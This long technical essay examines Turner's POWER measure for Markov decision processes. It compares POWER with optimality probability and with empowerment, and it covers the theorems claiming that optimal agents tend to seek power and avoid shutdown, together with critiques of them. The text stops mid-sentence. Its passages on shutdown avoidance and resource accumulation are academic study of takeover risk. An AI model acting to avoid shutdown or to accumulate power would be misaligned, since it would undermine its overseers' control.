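Near γ = 0, the agent picks whichever of the hall and the porch has the higher reward, so each is chosen half the time. The eight extra rooms have almost no effect on the choice, although the difference in POWER is as large as at γ = 1.

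Turner proves in the 2020 draft that choices become greedy in this way for any continuous IID reward distribution. Suppose the next reward is δ higher on one path than on another, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The path with the lower next reward can make up at most 1 per step afterwards, a discounted total of γ/(1−γ), so it can be optimal only if δ is below γ/(1−γ). With two successors and uniform rewards, the chance that the gap is this small is about 2 per cent at γ = 0.01 and 21 per cent at γ = 0.1. At γ = 0.01, the agent therefore takes the higher immediate reward for at least 98 per cent of goals.

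If mean rewards differ between states, the reward on arrival can reverse the comparison. Suppose the hall always has reward 0 and the porch always has reward 1/2, while the rewards of the ten terminal rooms remain uniform and independent. The POWER of the hall and the porch doesn't change, because it excludes those two rewards. But at any discount factor below 1/3, entering the porch is optimal for every goal in the distribution. Even if the hall led to the best possible room and the porch to the worst, the difference wouldn't make up for the half point lost at the first step.

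For short horizons, comparing the successor states' average optimal values therefore makes more sense than comparing their POWER. Average optimal value includes the reward on arrival, and at γ = 0.1 it correctly ranks the porch (0.556) above the hall (0.1). But because it is an average, an action that leads to a state with higher average optimal value can still be optimal for fewer reward functions.

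### Large gains and frequent gains

POWER is a mean, so a large gain for a few goals can outweigh a small loss for many. The probability that an action is optimal depends only on the share of goals for which it is best, not on the size of its advantage. Suppose an agent chooses between two terminal rooms. The first is worth 1 for a random tenth of goals and 0 for the rest, and the second is always worth 0.05. The first room has a POWER of 0.1 and the second has a POWER of 0.05, but entering the second is optimal for 90 per cent of goals.

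That example uses different reward distributions for the two rooms, but the effect also occurs with IID reward. In one such case, the agent can go from the start to a terminal state W, or to a state X whose only exit leads to a terminal state Y. Each state's reward has density 2x. Neither W nor X offers any further choice, so each has a POWER of 2/3, the mean reward. The average rescaled return from going to either is also 2/3.

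Going to W gives the agent one random reward, w, forever. Going to X gives it (1−γ)x + γy, a weighted average of two independent draws. The probability that w is below any value v is v², so the probability that X is the better choice is the average of ((1−γ)x + γy)². The mean of each reward's square is 1/2, and the mean of the product xy is 4/9, which gives

P(X is optimal) = 1/2 − γ(1−γ)/9.

At γ = 1/2, X wins with probability 0.472. The distribution has a long tail of low rewards, which pulls its mean of 2/3 below its median of about 0.707, so a single draw exceeds 2/3 with probability 5/9. Averaging two draws brings the result closer to 2/3, so W wins slightly more often. When X wins, its average margin is about 12 per cent larger than W's, so the two mean returns are equal.

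X and W have exactly the same POWER, so a small change in reward is enough to give X the higher POWER. Adding 0.02 to Y's reward for every goal raises X's POWER to 0.687 and leaves W's at 0.667, but at γ = 1/2, X is still optimal for only 48.6 per cent of goals.

This effect does not appear when rewards are uniform. The probability that w is below v is then v, so the chance that X wins equals its average return, which is exactly 1/2 at every discount factor. A check that uses only uniform rewards can therefore miss the effect.

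Turner makes the same point in his 2019 draft, and the general point holds, but his formula and explanation don't seem to fit the distribution he states. He gives the probability for one side as (10 + 3γ − 3γ²)/20 when rewards have the cumulative distribution x² (density 2x), and he attributes the advantage to the average of two draws. In the graph with W, X and Y, that formula follows from the cumulative distribution x³, and it is the probability that the single draw wins.

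The 2021 paper also describes optimality probability in the graph with S, A and B as reflecting something like the "median" optimal value, and POWER as reflecting the mean. This fits the values at γ = 0.9, where going to B is better for 65 per cent of goals, but only by 0.036 on average after rescaling. Going to A is better for the other 35 per cent, by 0.24 on average. An agent that had to choose before learning its goal would therefore do better on average by going to A.

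But the losses from going to A are small only because the agent can move on to B one step later. Without that move, A would be a dead end, and both the average and the count would favour B. The average and the count therefore favour different actions because of the unused detour through A to B. The "median" description is accurate for this graph, but it doesn't explain that difference.

### Dividing the average among courses of action

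An identity in the 2019 draft shows how the two measures are connected. Suppose ties have zero probability. We can then sort the goals into groups according to which course of action is best from a state, and average within each group. Here a course of action means one set of discounted visit counts. The state's average optimal value is

the sum, over courses of action, of (probability that it is optimal) × (its average return when it is optimal).

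Optimality probability is one of two factors in each term. A course of action can add a lot to the average because it is best under many goals, or because it yields a lot of reward under the few goals where it is best.

Turner calls each term the contribution of a course of action. The 2019 draft describes these as contributions to POWER, but it doesn't rescale them, so they add up to average optimal value. The 2020 draft rescales them so that they add up to POWER.

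For S at γ = 0.9, with uniform rewards and the courses through C and D grouped together, the rescaled terms are:

| Course of action | Probability that it is optimal | Average return when optimal | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A and stay | 0.350 | 0.760 | 0.266 |
| Go to B, then to C or D | 0.650 | 0.721 | 0.468 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.734 |

Staying at A earns slightly more when it is optimal, but it is optimal much less often, so the courses through B contribute more.

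The goals divide the same way for an agent that starts at A instead of S, since it faces the same choice between A and B. Of A's POWER of 0.734, 0.468 comes from goals for which the agent should leave A. Nearly two thirds of A's POWER therefore comes from goals for which an agent at S should not go to A.

Turner warns in the 2019 draft that the POWER of the next state differs from the contribution of the courses that run through it. The draft's theorem that power is "roughly instrumentally convergent" compares contributions. An action's contribution already includes its optimality probability as a factor, so large contributions unsurprisingly go with high probabilities. The theorem doesn't show the same for the POWER of the next state, which would require further conditions on the environment.

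### Optimality probability as a slope

Economists who study choices between separate options, such as driving and taking the train, use a result that connects the same two quantities. They give each option a fixed value plus a random part, and call the expected value of the best option the surplus. *Discrete choice prox-functions on the simplex* (2019) states that the partial derivative of the surplus with respect to one option's fixed value is the probability that this option is best. This is the Williams–Daly–Zachary theorem, which *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) traces to papers by Williams in 1977 and by Daly and Zachary in 1978.

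Suppose a railway cuts every fare by a penny. People who already take the train each gain a penny, and people who drive gain nothing, except for the few who were almost indifferent and now switch. The average gain is a penny times the share of people who take the train.

To apply this to a decision process, we can add a bonus t to the agent's reward if its first move from S is to A. We add it only once, even if the agent later returns to S. The bonus raises optimal value by t for goals under which A is already the better move, and doesn't change it for goals under which B is better by more than t. Under the remaining goals, B is better by less than t, and the share of such goals shrinks to zero as t does. The slope of average optimal value at t = 0 is therefore the optimality probability of going to A.

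*Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2026) states the theorem for random parts with a continuous density that is positive at every combination of values. Action values in a decision process don't meet this condition, because they are bounded and often depend on the same rewards. The argument with the bonus still works, since it requires only that ties between actions have zero probability.

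At γ = 0.9, S has an average optimal value of 7.11 with uniform rewards. A bonus of 0.001 for going to A raises this value by about 0.00035, and the same bonus for going to B raises it by about 0.00065. Dividing these increases by 0.001 recovers the probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. Multiplying the increases by (1−γ)/γ, which is one ninth, gives the corresponding changes in POWER(S).

The POWER of S thus comes from the level of a function, and the optimality probabilities at S are that function's slopes. The POWER of A comes from the level of a different function, one state further on. Deleting the move from A to B therefore leaves the POWER of S and both optimality probabilities unchanged, but at γ = 0.9 it lowers the POWER of A from 0.734 to 0.5.

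The surplus is also convex, as *A Distributionally Robust Random Utility Model* (2023) notes, so raising an option's fixed value never makes it less likely to be best. At γ = 0.9, a one-time bonus of about 0.135 is enough to make going to A optimal for half of goals. That is less than 2 per cent of the average optimal value at S, which again shows that taking the detour reduces value only slightly for many goals.

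The probability that an action is optimal is easier to estimate by counting how often it is optimal than by measuring a slope. The sampling program that estimates POWER already finds the optimal policy for each sampled goal, so it can also record which first action is best. With 18,400 sampled goals, an estimated probability of 0.35 has a standard error of about 0.0035.

When γ is close to 1, counting the goals for which each action is optimal requires more accurate solutions than estimating POWER does. If B is the better choice, going to A first lowers the rescaled value by only (1−γ)(Z−a). At γ = 0.999, an error of 0.0001 in the rescaled values is negligible for POWER, but it is larger than the difference between A and B whenever Z exceeds a by less than 0.1. This happens for about a tenth of all goals, and the program could record the wrong action for any of them.

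## When higher POWER and optimal action do go together

In the graph where the two measures disagree, the agent can reach the same final rooms by either route, so the detour adds POWER that is useful for few goals. The measures usually agree when two actions lead to separate parts of an environment and one part offers everything the other does. The main theorems of the 2021 paper cover such cases, ranking actions by both POWER and optimality probability for "most" (in a special sense) reward distributions.

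### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

The orbit of a reward distribution is the set of all distributions we can get by permuting its rewards among the states. A single reward function also counts as a distribution, one that always yields that function. Suppose an environment has eight states and a reward function gives 1 to one state, 0.9 to another and 0 to the other six. There are 8 × 7 = 56 ways to place the two nonzero rewards, so the orbit has 56 members.

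Definition 6.5 compares two quantities, such as the POWER of two states or the optimality probabilities of two actions. The first is at least as large as the second "for most distributions" if every orbit has at least as many distributions where the first is strictly larger as distributions where the second is.

The paper's first figure shows an environment with eight states, including the terminal, left and right states from earlier examples. From the start, the agent can shut down by moving to the terminal state, or go to a left or right entrance. The left entrance leads to the left state and its neighbour, and the right entrance to the right state and its neighbour. The agent can stay in the right state or its neighbour, but on the left it must leave the neighbour immediately. It can never go back to the start.

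For an agent that maximises average reward here, going right is optimal and going left isn't in 22 of the 56 arrangements. The reverse is true in 17. The two moves tie in the other 17, mostly because shutting down is best. This orbit satisfies the definition because 22 is more than 17, even though 22 is only 39 per cent of the arrangements. "Most" therefore guarantees only that at least half of each orbit ranks the first quantity at least as high as the second, as 39 of the 56 members do here (the 22 plus the 17 ties), not that a majority ranks it strictly higher.

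An IID distribution is the only member of its orbit, because permuting identical, independent draws changes nothing. For such a distribution, a result about "most" becomes an ordinary inequality. With uniform IID rewards and an agent maximising average reward, the figures are:

| First move | POWER of the next state at γ = 1 | Probability that the move is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.667 | 0.471 |
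| Left | 0.583 | 0.294 |
| Shut down | 0.500 | 0.235 |

The definition gives every member of an orbit the same weight, so the count is not the probability that a real agent has such a goal. Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* explains the definition correctly in words, but its formula requires strictly more members on one side, which would make the theorems false. For example, a goal that rewards every state equally is the only member of its orbit and favours neither side, so both counts are zero and neither is strictly larger.

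### The swapping argument

Suppose a goal makes going left strictly better than going right. Now swap the rewards of the two entrances, of the left and right states, and of their two neighbours, leaving the start and terminal states unchanged. The agent can now collect on the right, at the same time steps, any rewards it could previously collect on the left, so going right is worth at least as much as going left was before. Going left is now worth no more than going right was before, because any rewards the agent can now collect on the left were previously available on the right. The swapped goal therefore favours going right.

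Swapping twice restores the original goal, so no two goals have the same twin. The goals that favour left therefore can't outnumber those that favour right within any orbit.

The argument doesn't work in the other direction. If the right neighbour is worth 1, the left state 0.9 and everything else 0, the agent should go right and stay in the neighbour. After the swap, the 1 is in the left neighbour, where the agent can't stay. Moving in and out of it earns an average of 0.5 a step, while the right state is now worth 0.9, so going right is optimal for both goals.

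### Propositions 6.6 and 6.9

Proposition 6.6 compares two states by the discounted visit counts available from each. The first state's options contain a copy of the second's if swapping some pairs of states turns every set of counts that is available from the second and strictly best for some goal into a set available from the first. In that case, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions, at every γ from 0 to 1. If the first state also has an unmatched set of counts that is strictly best for some goal, then the second state does not have at least as much POWER as the first for most distributions, at any γ strictly between 0 and 1.

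The right state contains a copy of the left state's options, and the left state contains a copy of the terminal state's. At γ = 0, the right and left states both have a POWER of 2/3 with uniform IID rewards, which shows why the strict part leaves out the endpoints. Each comparison covers only one pair of states, so the distributions for which the right state ranks above the left may differ from those for which the left state ranks above the terminal state.

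Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and b, available in the same state s. The courses of action that start with a must contain a copy of those that start with b. Two results then hold for most distributions, again at every γ from 0 to 1:

- If the agent can't return to s after taking b, the states that a leads to have at least as much expected POWER as those that b leads to.
- If the agent can reach the states beyond a and b only by first taking one of these actions, or an action with identical effects, a has at least as high an optimality probability as b.

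The first result needs its condition because an agent that could come back after taking b would still have all of a's options. The swapping argument needs the second condition because the swap changes the rewards that follow both a and b, so a third action leading to the same places could become the best one after the swap. In the paper's figure, the only other action is shutting down, and the swap doesn't affect its value.

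The hall with nine exits and the porch with one, from the previous section, meet all these conditions. Swapping the porch with the hall, and the porch's terminal room with one of the hall's nine, turns the porch's only course of action into one of the hall's. This is why entering the hall was optimal at least as often as entering the porch at every discount factor with uniform IID rewards. The fixed rewards that favoured the porch at low discount factors gave 1/2 to the porch and 0 to the hall. The same swap gives the 1/2 to the hall, and the resulting rewards favour the hall.

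The graph that separates the two measures has no such copy. An agent that goes straight to B visits B once and then stays in C or D forever. An agent that goes to A either stays there forever or passes through both A and B before reaching C or D. For γ strictly between 0 and 1, no relabelling of states makes the visit counts from either choice match those from the other.

A row of rooms can also lack a copy. Suppose one-way doors join four rooms in a row, the agent can stay in any of them, and the last room represents shutdown. At γ = 1 with uniform IID rewards, the first room has a POWER of 4/5 and the second has 3/4, so staying in the first room keeps the most POWER. But staying there is optimal for only a quarter of goals, because one of the other three rooms is usually better.

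### What changes at a discount factor of one

The POWER ranking of the lobby and the tunnel from an earlier example reverses at γ = 1/2, so proposition 6.6, which holds at every γ, can't rank them. At γ = 1 only long-run visit frequencies matter, and proposition 6.12 compares only those. If the frequencies available from one state contain a copy of the ones from another state that are strictly best for some goal, the first state has at least as much POWER at γ = 1 for most distributions. The tunnel leads to nine terminal states and the lobby to one, so the tunnel ranks higher, and the forced step at the start of the tunnel makes no difference.

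Theorem 6.13 applies the same idea to where agents end up. It compares two sets of long-run state frequencies available from one starting state. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, and any other useful frequencies involve entirely different states, then for most distributions the larger set is at least as likely as the smaller to contain an average-optimal outcome.

This ranks destinations rather than first moves. In the graph with the detour, the theorem implies that A, C and D together contain an average-optimal outcome at least as often as C and D do, but it doesn't determine whether an agent heading for C should pass through A.

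When two actions lead to disjoint sets of outcomes, the agent's final outcome determines which action it took first. If one set contains a copy of the other, then for most reward distributions the action leading to it gives more POWER and is more likely to be optimal for average reward. Suppose one branch is a passage whose first state is ten forced steps from a junction with three terminal rooms, and the other branch leads directly to a junction with two. With uniform IID rewards, the passage has a POWER of 3/4 at γ = 1, compared with 2/3 for the other branch, and entering the passage is average-optimal for 3/5 of goals.

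Turner and colleagues use a corollary of this theorem to argue that average-optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. If an agent can stay forever in any of several states, for most distributions it is at least as likely to end up somewhere else as in any particular one of them. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes open. The corollary also applies to ordinary resting places. In the row of four rooms, staying in the first room and ending in the shutdown room are each best for a quarter of goals, so the corollary gives as much reason to expect an agent to avoid one as the other.

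Since POWER is continuous in γ, a strict POWER ranking at γ = 1 also holds for the same distribution at discount factors close enough to 1. How close γ must be depends on the delays. The passage of ten forced steps has more POWER than the other branch only when γ¹⁰ is above 2/3, which requires γ to be above 0.960. With a hundred forced steps, γ must be above 0.996.

The paper leaves the corresponding step for optimality probability to future work, and Turner's follow-up moved away from optimal policies instead. For a two-way fork with disjoint outcomes and continuous IID rewards, the argument is short. For almost every goal, one branch has a strictly higher long-run average reward. The rescaled values of the two branches change continuously with γ, so that branch is also better at every γ above some threshold. The threshold differs between goals, but the share of goals whose threshold lies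 above γ shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. The optimality probabilities therefore approach their average-reward values, as they do for the hall and the porch. This argument doesn't settle cases where the two branches are tied at γ = 1, because early rewards could then make either branch better.

If outcomes overlap, as they do for the lobby's nine exits, the probabilities may not approach the average-reward values at all.

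### Do permutation counts predict behaviour?

The theorems make no assumptions about how people choose an agent's goal. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make. A result about arbitrary goals shows at most that designers should use some judgment.

His later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the objection further. An agent acts on its own goal, not on permutations of it. Thorstad imagines an agent in the environment from the paper's figure that values shutdown at 3, each of the two rooms on the left at 2, each of the two on the right at 1, and everything else at 0, so it shuts itself down. There are 1,680 distinct ways to rearrange those values, and for an agent maximising average reward, shutdown is optimal in only 470 of them. But the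 count matters only if the agent could easily have had one of the other arrangements.

Thorstad uses the example of an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100, and it isn't just luck that these values aren't reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to the options reduces the share of permutations of his values in which helping is best from 1 in 2 to 1 in 4, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

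This seems right. A count over an orbit becomes a prediction only if design and training make the members roughly equally likely, and the theorems give no reason to think they do. But the objection doesn't show that trained agents will have safe goals. Thorstad thinks that a superintelligent agent with imperfect training data would still reliably learn that disempowering humanity is worse than shutting itself down. This claim about learning needs separate evidence.

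In their follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli address a different worry, that trained agents are rarely optimal. They show that a "retargetable" decision procedure is enough to produce the tendency, even if it isn't optimal. Retargetable roughly means that changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect the procedure's choices from one set of outcomes to another. This includes some agents that settle for a good enough option. But the argument still relies on counting parameter settings, so Thorstad's question about which settings designers and training will produce remains.

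Turner has since become more critical of the original work. In May 2023 he added a note to his post about the results, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects that it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. Reward changes a system during training, but the trained system need not have reward as its goal, so counting reward functions is not the same as counting the goals that training produces. This doesn't affect the mathematics of POWER, but it weakens the inference from a POWER ranking to the behaviour of a trained system.

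### Adding rooms to the shutdown state

Thorstad also argues that if the theorems did describe a real danger, the danger would be easy to remove. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything on the left and right, and proposition 6.9 then favours entering it.

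Thorstad sees two possible replies. Defenders of the theorems could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers have a simple fix. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would recognize that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. In that case, we can't learn much about ordinary shutdown by counting states either.

The second reply is more plausible, and the probabilities show how much it matters. Suppose Dreamland has 100 rooms with independent uniform rewards. For an agent maximising average reward, entering it is optimal for about 97 per cent of goals. If all 100 rooms share a single uniform reward, Dreamland is no better than one terminal state, and the figure falls to 23.5 per cent. The earlier example of a room split in two by a light switch had the same problem on a smaller scale.

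Orbits don't solve this problem. If the states outside Dreamland have independent rewards, every other member of the shared-reward distribution's orbit gives at least one room in Dreamland a separate reward. The theorem still holds for the orbit as a whole, but only because the orbit includes distributions that give separate rewards to rooms whose differences nobody cares about. So before using the theorems to compare two parts of an environment, we need some reason to think that their extra states differ in ways that matter for plausible goals.

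### From more options to power over people

Even if agents tended to keep their options open, they wouldn't necessarily disempower humanity. Thorstad calls the move from the first claim to the second "premise shifting". The theorems concern shutdown and keeping options open, while the argument for catastrophe depends on agents pursuing power to a catastrophic degree. An agent with high POWER is well placed to achieve its goals, which could include saving the whales.

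Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They present this as an extrapolation and state that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. POWER in a single-agent model can't settle the question, because one agent's gain need not be another's loss. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) imagines friends ordering a pizza. Each would accept whatever toppings another suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza. Agents compete when they want different things and won't give way.

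Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes two claims that people often conflate: that having power would help with most goals, and that seeking it would be rational. Being a billionaire would help Gallow, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. The difference between a state's POWER and the probability that going there is optimal formalizes this distinction.

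Gallow then asks what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were random. In a one-off choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more actions, it is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. In one three-action example, the probabilities are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. When choices come in sequence, the agent is also biased towards actions that allow more choices later. This matches the direction of Turner's theorems, but Gallow doesn't consider it a bias towards power in any ordinary sense.

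He also points out that Turner and colleagues let different actions lead to the same outcome, whereas a real agent could care about how it got there. In the graph with the detour, if reaching C through A counts as a different outcome from reaching it directly, going to A leads to three possible final outcomes and going straight to B leads to two. The outcomes no longer overlap, so the start becomes a proper fork. With IID rewards at γ = 1, going to A is then optimal for 3/5 of goals instead of 1/3, and the two measures agree. Whether they agree can therefore depend on how much history the modeller includes in a state.

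### How far ignorance about goals can take us

Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim that power is useful for most goals. His agents choose between branches of a decision tree, and their utilities for the final outcomes come from a distribution that favours no outcome over another. If one branch offers a relabelled copy of everything a second branch offers, an agent with randomly drawn utilities is at least as likely to choose the first branch as the second. This closely parallels the swapping argument, but without discounting or a reward at every step.

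Extra options don't always make agents more likely to choose a branch. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of these, so the lower branch contains a copy of the upper lottery plus an extra option. But an agent goes down only if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, which is true half the time.

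He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of branches and still predict what random agents will prefer. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One branch lets the agent rule out any one of them and draw from the other nine at random. The other lets it choose one outcome to have a probability of 3/12, while the rest have 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 from the first branch and 11/12 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second.

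Neither type of agent favors particular outcomes, so permuting the outcomes doesn't help decide between the branches. POWER can rank the branches only because it requires a reward distribution, and the ranking depends on which type of agent that distribution describes.

The exception, according to Tarsney, is an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would want that power, unless the alternative was already very good or gaining it required a large sacrifice. In a world of many competing agents, where nobody can expect such control and seeking it is risky, he thinks knowing that power is useful may help us relatively little in predicting what an agent will do.

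## Measuring power with a fixed horizon or a limited agent

Defining POWER requires a distribution over goals, a discount factor, and an agent that finds the best policy for every goal. Other measures drop one or more of these requirements. The oldest is empowerment, which uses neither goals nor a discount factor and measures how much an agent's next few actions can affect the state it ends up in.

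### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. Suppose an agent picks its next n actions at random, and an observer who sees only the state n steps later tries to work out what the actions were. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much the state tells the observer. It depends on how the agent randomises, and empowerment is the largest value that any way of randomising can give:

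Eₙ(s) = max of I(a₁, …, aₙ; sₙ), starting from state s.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that the randomising that achieves this maximum is not how an agent that seeks empowerment behaves. The randomising is used only to score the state.

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can be in after exactly n steps. Eight reachable states give log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and a terminal state gives 0. Unreliable moves lower empowerment. At the robot's dock, one-step empowerment is 1 bit on a dry floor and about 0.62 bits on the slippery floor, where leaving succeeds with probability 0.8.

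Empowerment with horizon n = 10 depends only on where the agent can be at step ten. POWER with discount factor γ = 0.9 also has a typical horizon of ten steps, but it gives weight to every future step, and 35 per cent of that weight falls after the tenth. The table compares the two measures on environments from earlier sections, with uniform IID rewards for POWER. The plus-shaped grid is the one where the agent has to move at every step.

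| State | E₁ | E₂ | E₃ | POWER at γ = 0 | POWER at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 3.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| Tunnel | 0 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| Centre of the plus-shaped grid | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.800 | 0.650 |
| Left state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.583 |
| Right state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Both measures reverse the ranking of the lobby and the tunnel as the horizon grows, empowerment abruptly between n = 1 and n = 2 and POWER gradually.

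### Two failures of a fixed horizon

In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary and doesn't account for the agent's discount factor. They also describe two kinds of environment in which empowerment is misleading.

At the centre of the plus-shaped grid, empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it has no limit as n grows. After an odd number of steps the agent can be in any of the four arms, and after an even number it must be back in the centre, so empowerment alternates between 2 bits and 0. POWER doesn't oscillate in this way as γ approaches 1.

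The second is a pair of environments that have equal empowerment at every n, although one gives the agent more control. In a simple version, the agent enters one of two rooms and then one of two terminal rooms. In the "linked" building, each first room leads only to its own terminal room. In the "free" building, each first room leads to both terminal rooms. In both buildings, the agent can reach two rooms after one step and two after any larger number of steps, so empowerment is always 1 bit. But if a goal rewards the first room on the left and the terminal room on the right, the agent can collect both rewards in the free building and only one in the linked building. With uniform IID rewards and γ = 1/2, POWER at the start is 0.667 in the free building and 0.617 in the linked one.

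Turner and colleagues suggest a possible fix, measuring the information that actions carry about the whole sequence of states when the agent follows stationary policies, which always treat the same state the same way. The linked building allows two sequences and now scores 1 bit, while the free building allows four and scores 2 bits. If we count deterministic policies, the left state scores 1 bit and the right state log₂ 3, or 1.58. One of the right state's three sequences alternates between two rooms, which is never strictly best for any goal, so it raises this version of empowerment without adding to POWER.

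*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) also uses whole sequences, over a window of T steps, but lets the agent's choices depend on everything that has happened so far. In a deterministic world, its measure is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable sequences. This can keep growing with T, as unscaled optimal value grows with γ, so comparing two states requires the same window for both. Over ten steps, the right state has 1,024 sequences, or 10 bits, and the left state has 144, or about 7.2 bits.

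Another way to avoid an arbitrary n is to draw the number of steps at random. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a future state that is one step away with probability 1−γ, two steps away with probability (1−γ)γ, and so on. POWER gives future rewards the same weights. The agent chooses among policies, which the paper calls skills, and empowerment is the most information that the choice of skill can carry about that randomly timed state. At the centre of the plus-shaped grid, this is 2/(1+γ) bits, which approaches 1 bit as γ approaches 1 instead of oscillating. But the linked and free buildings both still score 1 bit at every γ, because the observer sees the agent at only one moment.

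### What empowerment does better

Empowerment needs no reward distribution, so nobody has to justify a choice of goals or a reward scale. It also distinguishes between states with many options better than POWER does. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, going from 512 terminal rooms to 1,024 raises POWER by about 0.001 but raises empowerment by one bit, as much as going from one room to two.

The modeller still has to decide what counts as a different outcome. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) builds this choice into its definition as a "sensor" that picks out the parts of the state the agent is trying to control. If nobody cares whether a room's light is on, we can leave the light out of the sensor, just as we could give the room the same reward lit or unlit when computing POWER.

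The choice of sensor can greatly change an agent's behaviour. Ji and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to seek empowerment in an arena with a ball. The robot walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there when they defined empowerment over all 42 variables, including its own joints, but went to the ball when they used only the ball's position. In Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, they defined empowerment over the agent's inventory. Without any reward from the game, the agent gathered materials, made tools and fought off enemies. Early in training it also built shelters at night. It unlocked seven or eight achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier exploration method.

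The results support the old idea that an agent can seek resources without a goal that explicitly includes them. But they don't test Turner's theorems, because the researchers trained this agent to seek power directly, and the theorems are about agents pursuing other goals.

Leaving goals out also has a drawback. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a robot that can give a human control of either a board of seven switches or the routes to four things the human might want. Over three steps, the switchboard gives the human 9 bits of empowerment and the routes give 3.7. A robot maximising the human's empowerment would choose the switchboard, leaving the human unable to reach any of the four goals. POWER can use what we know about the likely goals. Empowerment makes more sense when we know little about them but can specify which variables matter and over how many steps.

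### Suboptimal POWER

Some winning policies are useless to the agent because it has no way to find them. There is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, and POWER counts it, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues deal with this in another appendix by replacing the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. A function they call pol takes a reward function and a discount factor and returns a policy. For γ strictly between 0 and 1, suboptimal POWER is

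POWER^pol(s, γ) = E[(1−γ) × V^pol(s′, γ)],

where V^pol is the value of the policy that pol returns, s′ is the next state under that policy, and the average covers both the goals and any randomness. At γ = 1 the definition takes a limit. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER. To estimate it by computer, we evaluate the agent's own policy for each sampled goal instead of solving for the best one.

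In one example, the agent has 10 to the power 10¹⁰ actions. At the start, half the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half lead to terminal state 1 and half to terminal state 2. On the right, one action leads to terminal state 3, one leads to terminal state 4, and all the rest lead to terminal state 5. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will soon find states 1, 2 and 5, but it will almost certainly never find states 3 and 4.

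| What the agent knows | POWER^pol at the start, γ = 1 | With uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | Mean reward | 0.500 |
| How to reach three of the terminal states | Expected best of three draws | 0.750 |
| Everything | Expected best of five draws | 0.833 |

So the agent gains power by learning, even though the environment stays the same. The ranking of the two branches also depends on what the agent knows. With uniform rewards, an agent that knows of three terminal states has a suboptimal POWER of 2/3 on the left and 1/2 on the right, while ordinary POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. Anyone using ordinary POWER to predict where a limited agent will be most capable could therefore pick the wrong branch.

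Because pol takes the discount factor as an input, changing γ can change the agent's behaviour as well as the weights on its rewards. Suppose a planner works well up to γ = 0.9 but fails on longer horizons and acts at random. At the right state, with uniform rewards, its suboptimal POWER jumps from 2/3 down to 1/2 as γ passes 0.9. Ordinary POWER can't jump like this. Under IID rewards, ordinary POWER also can't fall below the mean reward, but suboptimal POWER can. An agent that always went to the worse of two terminal rooms would score 1/3, below the mean of 1/2.

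This version also resolves the earlier objection about the paperclip machine, since pol can represent a machine that makes paperclips brilliantly and does everything else badly. But pol is hard to determine, because we need to know how the agent would behave under goals it doesn't have.

*Active Inference* (2026) draws a similar distinction between three kinds of empowerment. "Objective" empowerment is calculated from how the environment really works, "subjective" empowerment is calculated from the agent's beliefs about it, and "true" empowerment is what the agent can actually do. True empowerment is the closest of the three to suboptimal POWER. A person who wrongly believes that every door is unlocked has more subjective empowerment than true empowerment.

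### Measuring the power of people

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham want AI systems to protect and increase human power, so their measure has to allow for human mistakes. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), a goal is a set of states that a person might want to reach. For each possible goal g, the system uses a model of human behaviour to estimate C(g), the discounted probability that the person would attain it if they tried. The person's power, in bits, is

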